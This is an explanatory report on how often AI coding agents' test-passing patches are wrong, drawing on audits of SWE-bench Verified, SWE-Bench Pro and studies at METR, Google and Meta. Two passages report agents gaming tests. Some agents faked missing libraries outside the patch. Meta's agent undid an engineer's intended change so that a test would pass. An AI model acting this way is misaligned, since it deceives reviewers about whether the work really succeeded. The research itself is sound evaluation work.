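*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) tested a tool that groups similar patches and shows the values that variables take when the buggy program and the candidate patches run. 28 programmers had up to 20 minutes per bug to pick the correct patch from a list of 7 to 33 plausible ones. Without the tool, but with an ordinary debugger available, 20 of the 28 chose correctly, in an average of 11.75 minutes. With the tool, all 28 chose correctly, in an average of 7.51 minutes. The task was easier than an audit because every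 list contained a correct patch, whereas a reviewer with a single patch cannot assume it is right.

### Knowing that AI wrote the patch

Reviewers may also judge a patch differently if they know AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

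Experiments have not consistently found that people are more cautious about changes labeled as machine-written. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-written slightly less often.

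## How often are test-passing patches by coding agents wrong?

One detailed audit of SWE-bench Verified estimated that about 11% of the passing patches from three agents were wrong. Another rejected about 20% of the passing patches from 30 later agents. All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and both rates depend heavily on how the auditors looked for faults and handled unclear cases.

### Running all the developers' tests

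Wang and colleagues audited all 877 passing patches that CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands had submitted for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent had at most one patch per task. The paper does not name the language models behind the agents, but they predate its publication in March 2025.

Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each repository, not just those that the original pull request changed, first with the agent's patch and then with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. They reran these tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude any with unstable results, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces.

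| Agent | Passing patches | Failed other developer tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| **All three** | **877** | **68 (7.8%)** | | |

One of the 68 is CodeStory's patch for django-13279, a task about storing session data in an older format. The patch passes the benchmark's tests but fails another Django test, apparently because Django's existing code cannot decode the data the patched code writes. That test was already in the repository, in a file the pull request had not changed. Catching these 68 patches therefore took more computing time but no new tests.

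### How PatchDiff generates differential tests

To find faults that the developers' tests miss, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff. It uses a language model to write tests that give different results for an agent's patch and the reference patch. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch whose code is identical to the reference patch, apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that the patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself part of a test becomes a target. Developers already test these functions directly, so they probably have expectations about how they behave.
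3. It keeps up to ten targets, choosing those with the shortest chains.
4. For each target, it gives GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the call chains. The model writes ten test files that are meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
5. If a file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two rounds to repair them so that they pass with the reference patch.
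6. PatchDiff discards tests that directly call anything other than a target. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch, and keeps a test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 45 of the 68 that had failed developer tests. Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose Python version the tools support. PatchDiff flagged 56 of these and the other two flagged none, but Pynguin produced tests for only three patches and CoverUp for 40.

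### Inspecting the flagged patches

A flag means only that the two patches behave differently in at least one test. To find out how often the agent's patch was wrong, one researcher inspected a sample of 77 flagged patches and discussed the ambiguous ones with a colleague. They used the issue, the repository, both patches and all the test results. They called a patch correct if it met the requirements in the issue without introducing errors.

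| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: breaks something that worked before | 11 |
| Incorrect: fixes only part of the problem | 6 |
| Incorrect: makes an unnecessary and harmful change | 3 |
| Incorrect: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

The SymPy patch that accepts imaginary coordinates is one of the 11 that break something. LearnByInteract only partially fixed a scikit-learn clustering method that crashed when a user gave one of its settings as a fraction. After the patch, the method still raised an error for some fractions. In a Django task, the same agent fixed the bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. One of CodeStory's SymPy patches refers to an error type that it never defines. No test exposed this because none reached the faulty branch.

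Half of the 22 incorrect patches passed all the developers' tests. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of a change with no counterpart in the reference patch.

Of the four correct patches, two had failed tests that used invalid inputs. The other two differed from the reference patch only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue.

The researchers could not decide on the other 51 because their issues did not specify the disputed behavior. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a program saved a figure for later use. CodeStory's patch discards the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on, so the reloaded figure has no canvas, whereas the developers' patch keeps it available. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so neither the agent nor a reviewer could tell whether the reloaded figure should keep its canvas.

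### Estimating the wrong share from 77 patches

Wang and colleagues assume that incorrect patches are as common among all 260 flagged patches as in their sample, which gives about 74. They add the 23 patches that failed developer tests but that PatchDiff did not flag:

**(23 + 260 × 22/77) / 877 ≈ 11%**

This calculation treats all the uncertain patches as correct. The paper gives no figure for the opposite assumption, but the same arithmetic can supply one. If all 51 uncertain patches were wrong, 73 of the 77 would be incorrect:

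**(23 + 260 × 73/77) / 877 ≈ 31%**

The true share is probably well below 31%, because some of the differences must be acceptable choices. But 11% is probably too low, since it counts none of the uncertain cases as faults. It also counts 594 patches as correct because they passed all the developers' tests and PatchDiff did not flag them, but GPT-4o mini may have missed faults in some.

The sample is also small. Wang and colleagues put its margin of error at up to 9.4 percentage points, which would place the estimate between about 8% and 14%, even if every verdict is right. Without extrapolation, 79 patches (9%) failed developer tests or were judged incorrect by the researchers.

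The paper's abstract says that wrong patches inflate the agents' scores by 6.2 points on average, but its body says 6.4. The formula gives about 97 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts, or 6.5 points. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the 51 patches.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

SWE-ABS, which found the numeric-password fault in django-10973, covers far more patches. Yu and colleagues, who published it in March 2026, collected the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The agents date from May to December 2025 and use models such as Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

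In the first stage, SWE-ABS tries to cover code that the existing tests do not run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then writes a broader set of tests. It reviews these for any that require details of the reference patch that another correct patch could lack. For example, in a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one of its tests required the exact wording of an error message, so it wrote a replacement that checks only for a few key words and the names of the data columns involved.

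SWE-ABS then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched code or depend on it. If the tests don't run any one of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests that do.

In the second stage, SWE-ABS looks for faults that tests can miss even when they run the right lines. GPT-5 writes up to two deliberately wrong patches per task, which must pass the developers' tests but behave differently from the reference patch. Not all of them do, so three language models vote on whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. Yu and colleagues labeled 100 of these patches by hand as equivalent to the reference or not, and their labels matched the models' on 98.

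When a wrong patch passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that the wrong patch fails and the reference patch passes. When an invented patch behaves the same as the reference patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

One invented patch is for Astropy's reader for the QDP data format, in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. According to the issue, capitalization should not matter. The reference patch converts the word to capitals before checking it, while the invented patch accepts only "NO" and "no". The invented patch passes the developers' tests because none of them use "No". It would fail a test that did, and so would any agent's patch with the same gap.

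Most of the effect came from the first draft of the new tests, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. Covering more lines increased the average drop only to 11.3 points, while the invented patches increased it to 14.6.

### What the stronger tests rejected

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. An agent from the company Sonar rose from eighth to second.

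These 2,184 rejections fall in 251 of the 500 tasks, an average of nearly nine per affected task. They are not independent, because many agents make the same mistake when a task's tests have a gap, as they did with the Django password.

To see what was wrong, two of the researchers independently classified 100 of the rejected patches:

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
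| Wrong data type | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

One agent's patch, for example, used the wrong logic for the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages, which copies a record. Django showed the button only to users with permission to change records, and the developers' fix required permission to add them instead. The agent's patch required both permissions, so it still hid the button from users who could add records but not change them. The original tests did not include such a user.

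In another case, an agent changed how the documentation tool Sphinx prints Python expressions. Its patch correctly turns `A[(1, 2)]` into `A[1, 2]`, but it also turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

The classification does not show how many of the 100 patches were really correct, because its categories describe kinds of fault. SWE-ABS also has no equivalent of the "uncertain" verdict. The reference patch must pass its tests, so a test can require a choice that the developers made but the issue does not mention. The 20% may therefore include patches that Wang and colleagues would have called uncertain.

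Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that depended on details of the reference patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying binary data. The developers fixed the crash and shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required that limit, although the issue did not, so the test would reject a patch that fixed the crash but displayed longer text.

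The researchers revised or removed these tests before producing their main results. Leaving out all the new tests for these 53 tasks would have reduced the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. The 53 tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark, but even after the corrections they account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, or the original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak.

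Yu and colleagues report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the new tests reject.

### Differences between models and agents

Yu and colleagues also tested 29 model configurations in simple agents that work only by running shell commands. Dividing the drop in each score by the original score gives the share of that model's passing patches that SWE-ABS rejected. The table shows five of the configurations.

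| Model | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% |

Across all 29, the rejected share ranges from 21% to 34%. The strongest models are near the bottom of that range, but the differences are small given that the models' scores run from 8% to 74%. If all tasks were equally difficult and the tests caught a fixed share of wrong patches, the formula given earlier would predict a much larger gap. One likely reason the gap is smaller is that stronger models also pass harder tasks, where more of their patches may be wrong.

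The software around the model may matter as much as the model itself. Sonar's agent and a simple one called mini-SWE-agent both used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and had similar original scores, 75.0% and 70.6%. SWE-ABS rejected 14% of the passing patches from Sonar's agent and 23% of those from mini-SWE-agent.

SWE-Bench Pro, like SWE-bench Verified, has weak tests. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one of 13 agents had passed. In 97 of these tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The best agent had solved only 46% of SWE-Bench Pro, so a benchmark can be hard for agents and still accept wrong patches.

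### Earlier audits with UTBoost and SWE-Bench+

Two members of the SWE-ABS team had earlier worked on UTBoost (2025), which also uses a language model to write extra tests. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches, and the tests rejected only 105 (1.0%), in ten tasks. UTBoost does not identify which lines a patch affects or generate wrong patches to test against. Its low rejection rate shows that a patch can pass extra tests because they do not check the behavior it gets wrong.

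UTBoost's own evaluation found more faults than this comparison suggests. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches wrongly labeled as passing. It also found errors in the software that reads the test logs. Wu and colleagues report that correcting these errors alone changed the results for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller SWE-bench subset that shares some of Verified's tasks. The original results for those patches were wrong because the software misread the logs, not because the tests were at fault.

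SWE-Bench+ (2024), an older audit of a single agent and model on the full SWE-bench, classified passing patches by hand. It found that some tasks gave away the solution in the issue text and others had tests too weak to catch a wrong patch. A leaked solution makes the score misleading but does not make the patch wrong. Wang and colleagues also note that the full benchmark contains many poor-quality tasks.

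### Tests that reject correct patches

Wrong patches that pass make an agent's score too high, but correct patches that fail make it too low. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

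- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a specific implementation that the description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One example of the first kind comes from the code checker Pylint. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests can check anything. An example of the second kind is a SymPy task based on a pull request that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one.

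OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those that a strong model often failed. Unfair tests are a common reason for such failures, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported similar problems in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

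Of these faults, low test coverage is the one that lets incomplete fixes pass, while overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions mainly cause correct work to fail. The agent-assisted review found low coverage in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that wrongly accepts every patch has no failed attempts to record.

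These percentages are much lower than the 65% of sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which SWE-ABS rejected a passing patch, but the two studies use different thresholds. OpenAI counted a task only if reviewers judged its tests inadequate, whereas SWE-ABS counts a task if even one passing patch fails any of the new tests SWE-ABS adds.

In May 2026, the company Datacurve audited how accurately SWE-Bench Pro's tests grade agents' patches. According to VentureBeat, it chose 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If both figures are shares of all attempts, as the wording suggests, SWE-Bench Pro understated the agents' success by about 15 points. But some of the disagreements between the language model and the tests may be the language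 model's errors.

Datacurve applied the same method to DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten checks for each task, and found error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. However, *Veritas* (2026) reports that for 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference patch still gets full marks after one block of its changes is removed. Both findings can be true, because the checks may miss errors that agents rarely make, and some of the removed blocks may not have been needed for a correct fix.

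### Evidence on newer models

None of these audits gives the share of wrong patches for models released in the second half of 2026. Recent benchmarks test newer models but mostly report how many tasks the models pass.

The most direct example is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded another 89. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%.

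Part of the improvement comes from removing unfair failures. In one task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required names without the ".app" ending, but the original instructions did not say so. After the researchers added this requirement to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task, which none had solved before. They describe 27 repaired instructions in total. In the original version, every system had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

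The revision did much less about wrong patches that pass. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because of inadequate tests and added one assertion to the tests for another. One of the discarded tasks required the agent to add a cache, which stores data for quick retrieval. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything could pass. The engineers did not write new tests for such tasks, and the initial check for missing coverage involved reading the tests without running them. The 99.4% is therefore a pass rate, and some of the passing patches could still be wrong.

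Dan and colleagues found one way newer agents can pass with a patch that does not work elsewhere. When agents could not download a software library because they had no internet access, some made a fake version of it outside the patch. The patch passed on the agent's machine but failed on a clean copy, which lacked the fake library. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also did it. The revised benchmark tests every patch on a clean copy to prevent this.

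*PatchBench* (2026) covers a newer model and a different kind of task, repairing security flaws. One of its checks compares a program's output on harmless inputs, to catch patches that stop a crash but change the program's normal behavior. Without this check, the tested systems' scores would rise by 4.7 to 11.3 points, including 9.4 points for the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are percentages of all tasks, so the check catches a higher share of the patches that would otherwise pass. The results show that wrong patches remained common with at least one 2026 model, although results for security flaws may not apply to ordinary bugs.

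### Comparing the rates

| Study | Agents | Denominator | Method | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents, from March 2025 or earlier | 877 passing patches | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same three | 877 passing patches, extrapolated from 77 | Differential tests and inspection | About 11%, or 31% if every uncertain patch is wrong |
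| Yu and colleagues, using SWE-ABS | 30 agents, May to December 2025 | 11,041 passing patches | Generated tests, partly based on invented wrong patches | 19.8%, or 15.2% without the new tests for 53 tasks |
| Yu and colleagues, using UTBoost | The same 30 | The same 11,041 | Generated tests | 1.0% |
| Datacurve, reported by VentureBeat | Ten model configurations, tested by May 2026 | Apparently all attempts at 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Verdicts of a language model | 8.5% |

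An average of these rates would not describe any real group of patches. Datacurve's 8.5% appears to be a share of all attempts, while the other rates are shares of passing patches. If half the attempts had passed, for example, that 8.5% would be 17% of the passing patches.

The methods also differ in what they count as a wrong patch. SWE-ABS and UTBoost judged the same 11,041 patches, and one rejected about 20 times as many as the other. The increase from 11% in the first audit to 20% in the later one therefore does not show that agents became less reliable during 2025. The studies of SWE-bench Verified use the same 500 tasks, so they would not be independent even if they used the same method. Wu and colleagues likewise decline to combine such rates, and report each one with its original sample and procedure.

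*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs by OpenHands with eight models and called 10.7% of them "Lucky Passes". In these runs, the agent's patch passed the tests even though the agent had worked poorly, for instance by repeating failed attempts or not checking its changes. The 10.7% is not a rate of incorrect patches, because a patch from a disorderly run can still be correct.

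## What do maintainers and company engineers find when they review passing patches?

In a 2026 study, maintainers of three open-source projects rejected about 60% of the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They also rejected about a third of the human fixes they reviewed, even though their projects had merged them all. Some of the rejections were only about code quality, so the 60% is not a rate of incorrect patches. Engineers at Google checked more directly whether passing patches were correct, and their results varied widely with the kind of bug and the tests available.

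### METR's maintainer review

The research organization METR published the maintainer study in March 2026. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from earlier test runs with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. By METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failing patches they reviewed as a separate check.

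METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason for the request. They also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, and METR asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

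The maintainers knew that some of the patches were human-written, but not which ones. METR acknowledges that they may have recognized a fix that their own project had merged, or guessed from the style that a model had written a patch. Because they saw several patches for the same issue, METR spread these over separate rounds of review. It found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

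### The human baseline

METR mixed in 47 human-written reference patches, covering a random half of the issues, to see how maintainers treat code that is known to be good enough. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches but rated them, on average, 90% of the way to being ready to merge, which suggests that many of the rejections reflected personal judgment about finishing touches.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

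**adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68**

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%, where 0.68 is the acceptance rate for the human fixes. If they accepted its patches as often as the human fixes, it would score 100%. Patches that fail the tests count as rejected.

Across the five models, the adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages:

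| Average over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | About 58% |
| The maintainer accepts the patch | About 23% |
| Acceptance after the adjustment | About 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing agent patches, compared with 68% of the human fixes. The technology publication LeadDev reports that the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

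The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good agent patches as often as they rejected human patches that had already been merged. It also relies on only 47 human patches, and METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. If the maintainers accepted some human patches because they recognized them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is overstated.

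METR also tried counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, so maintainers' strictness about finishing touches does not explain the whole gap.

METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. This may be unfair to some agents, because OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are overly strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. METR had not picked these patches at random, but correcting for the error rate estimated from them gave similar results.

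### Differences between projects and over time

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so individual reviewers' standards could explain part of the difference between projects.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed over time, but this result was also uncertain.

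METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified do not vary much in length.

### Incorrect patches and poor code

Only some of the reasons for rejection mean that a patch is incorrect:

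| Main reason for rejection | Is the patch incorrect? |
|---|---|
| Core functionality: it does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Yes |
| It breaks other code | Yes |
| Code quality: it is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Not for this reason |
| Other, with no reason recorded | Unknown |

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed on core functionality. They accepted only a few more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus mainly turned patches that would have failed the tests into patches that passed and had only code quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

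The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. METR does not calculate an overall rate of incorrect patches from the rejection categories, and the 24-point gap cannot be used as that rate.

The maintainers' verdicts on correctness also have limits. Unlike most reviewers in the earlier audits, they knew their projects well, but they had no working test system for the old versions of the code. They may have missed faults in the patches they accepted and in those they rejected only for poor style.

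METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found that none of 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ready to merge. Four of the patches passed the tests, and only one of those four had a fault in its core functionality.

### How the review differed from normal development

The maintainers in the 2026 study worked without continuous integration, the system that projects normally use to build and test each proposed change automatically. They were also reviewing solutions to old issues, so they had to judge code that their projects had since changed.

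The study compared the agents' only attempts, made without feedback, with the human patches that the projects had finally merged. Human contributors usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

All the patches also came from a single agent design, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

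### Google's Passerine study

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) built Passerine, a simple coding agent for Google's code that used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They judged its passing patches only on whether each fixed the bug in the same way as the developers' patch.

The researchers drew the bugs from Google's internal issue tracker. Engineers had fixed each bug with a single patch between June 26 and August 30, 2024, a period the researchers chose partly to avoid contamination. They kept only fixes of under 150 lines, excluded reports with screenshots, and checked that each bug had fail-to-pass tests. They also removed bugs whose tests required a name or piece of text that an agent could not have worked out, as in the Pylint task described earlier.

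This left 178 bugs, 78 reported by people and 100 by automatic tools. Half of the tool reports came from sanitizers, which look for problems such as memory errors while a program runs. The other half came from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order they run in.

Passerine made 20 independent attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. A patch was plausible if it passed the tests that reproduced the bug. For machine-reported bugs, the report usually explained how to run those tests, so the agent could test its own patches. For bugs reported by people, the tests came from the developers' fix, and the agent could not see them.

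Three of the researchers then inspected the plausible patches, with one person examining each patch and consulting the other two on complex cases. They called a patch valid if its repair was semantically equivalent to the developers', even if it lacked the tests the developers had added.

| Source of the report | Bugs | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
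| Test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |
| **All machine-reported** | **100** | **73 (73%)** | **43 (43%)** |
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) |

Passerine found plausible patches for 73 machine-reported bugs and 20 bugs reported by people. It found no valid patch for 30 of the 73 (41%) and 6 of the 20 (30%).

The test-order bugs account for most of the difference. They occur when tests share data, so that one test affects the result of another. Passerine's patches had to pass only in the order that had exposed the problem, so a patch could pass even if the tests still interfered with each other in a different order. Rondon and colleagues suggest running the tests in more orders to catch such patches. They attribute the smaller gap for human-reported bugs to the developers' stricter tests.

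These figures count bugs, so they do not measure how many patches were wrong. A bug counts as having a valid patch if at least one of up to 20 plausible patches is valid, so a developer could still receive a wrong one.

### How often is a single patch acceptable?

In a later Google study, *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on 50 sanitizer bugs using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the patches that passed the reproduction test with the developers' fixes. On average, a randomly chosen passing patch was acceptable 50% of the time. Among four passing patches, the chance that at least one was acceptable rose to 74%.

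Some of the unacceptable patches may have stopped the reported error. Cambronero and colleagues give the example of a data race, in which parts of a program use the same data at the same time without proper coordination. Adding a lock, which makes one part wait for another, can remove the race, but Google's developers might still reject the patch if it locks more of the program than necessary.

The same study included two groups of bugs for which the patches from Google's agent had passed only the project's build and existing tests: 174 bugs reported by people, and 198 null-pointer errors that the agent had tried to repair in live use. A null-pointer error occurs when a Java program tries to use an object that does not exist. The people responsible for the code judged the patches they had reviewed, and the researchers judged the rest.

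| Bugs | Checks already passed | Single patch acceptable | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 reported by people | Build and existing tests | 14% | 29% |
| 198 null-pointer errors | Build and existing tests | 38% | 62% |
| 50 from sanitizers | Reproduction test | 50% | 62% |

For bugs reported by people, a patch counted as "acceptable" if it passed a held-out test that reproduced the bug. The 14% figure shows that passing the existing tests is weak evidence that a patch fixes a newly reported problem.

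For the last column, a language model wrote a description of what a good fix should do, then scored each patch against it. The researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth. This improved the set of patches developers would see but discarded most of the good ones. When a patch for a human-reported bug would pass the held-out test, the filter kept it only 16% of the time.

One patch that wrongly passed the filter was for a reported bug that required a change to number formatting in particular cases. Google's developers added an option to control the decimal point and set it where necessary. The agent instead changed a hard-coded setting from true to false, which affected every place that used the formatting code.

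Cambronero and colleagues also had a model read the human-reported bugs beforehand and skip those that the agent was unlikely to fix. The success rate, measured by held-out tests, rose from 11% without filters to 53% with both, but only 12 of the 174 bugs still had a patch to show. The researchers treat passing these tests as a close match for correctness, but Passerine had no valid patch for 6 of the 20 human-reported bugs where it passed such tests.

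### Meta's repairs of failing tests

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports how often engineers at Meta merged an agent's fixes. The agent starts from a failing test and uses a version of Meta's Llama model to look for a repair. Before an engineer sees the patch, the original test must pass, a language model must judge the patch acceptable, and the company's continuous-integration system must find no problems.

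From February through April 2025, the agent submitted 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 31.5% of those reviewed and 25.5% of those submitted.

Engineers had many reasons for not merging a patch. Of the 100 review comments the researchers classified, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Another six came from reviewers who did not know the code well enough to judge the patch. The merge rate can also overstate how many patches were correct, because engineers sometimes merged an incomplete fix that improved on the existing code.

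Some comments identified patches that passed the tests but would have done harm. Eleven comments pointed out that the agent didn't know how Meta used the software in production. One such patch would have removed a setting that a live program still needed.

Six other comments were about whether to change the program or the test. A test can fail because an engineer has deliberately changed the program and the test is out of date. The agent sometimes undid the engineer's change, which made the test pass but removed the new behavior. GenProg's patches had similarly passed tests by deleting functionality. Meta responded by adding a check for patches that came close to reversing the engineer's change, and it began letting the agent edit some tests.

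Engineers also labeled 244 of the agent's patches to benchmark the language-model judge, and called 57 of them (23%) acceptable. Maddila and colleagues do not say whether all 244 had passed their tests, so the 23% can't be read as the acceptance rate for passing patches.

### Maintainers' standards and newer models

For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from a benchmark for which maintainers wrote the criteria but did not review each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers decided in advance what a patch would need before they would merge it. Automated tests and a language model check each patch against those criteria.

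A patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Otherwise, its score also depends on less important qualities, such as readability. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of an earlier version of the benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch can meet every essential criterion and still lose points for quality. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's patches must therefore have met all the essential criteria.

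The remaining patches were not necessarily incorrect either, because some essential criteria concern how the code is written. One task in the original version asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was exactly what the maintainers wanted, but the patch failed an essential criterion because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

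## Do agents produce more wrong patches when they refine or train against tests?

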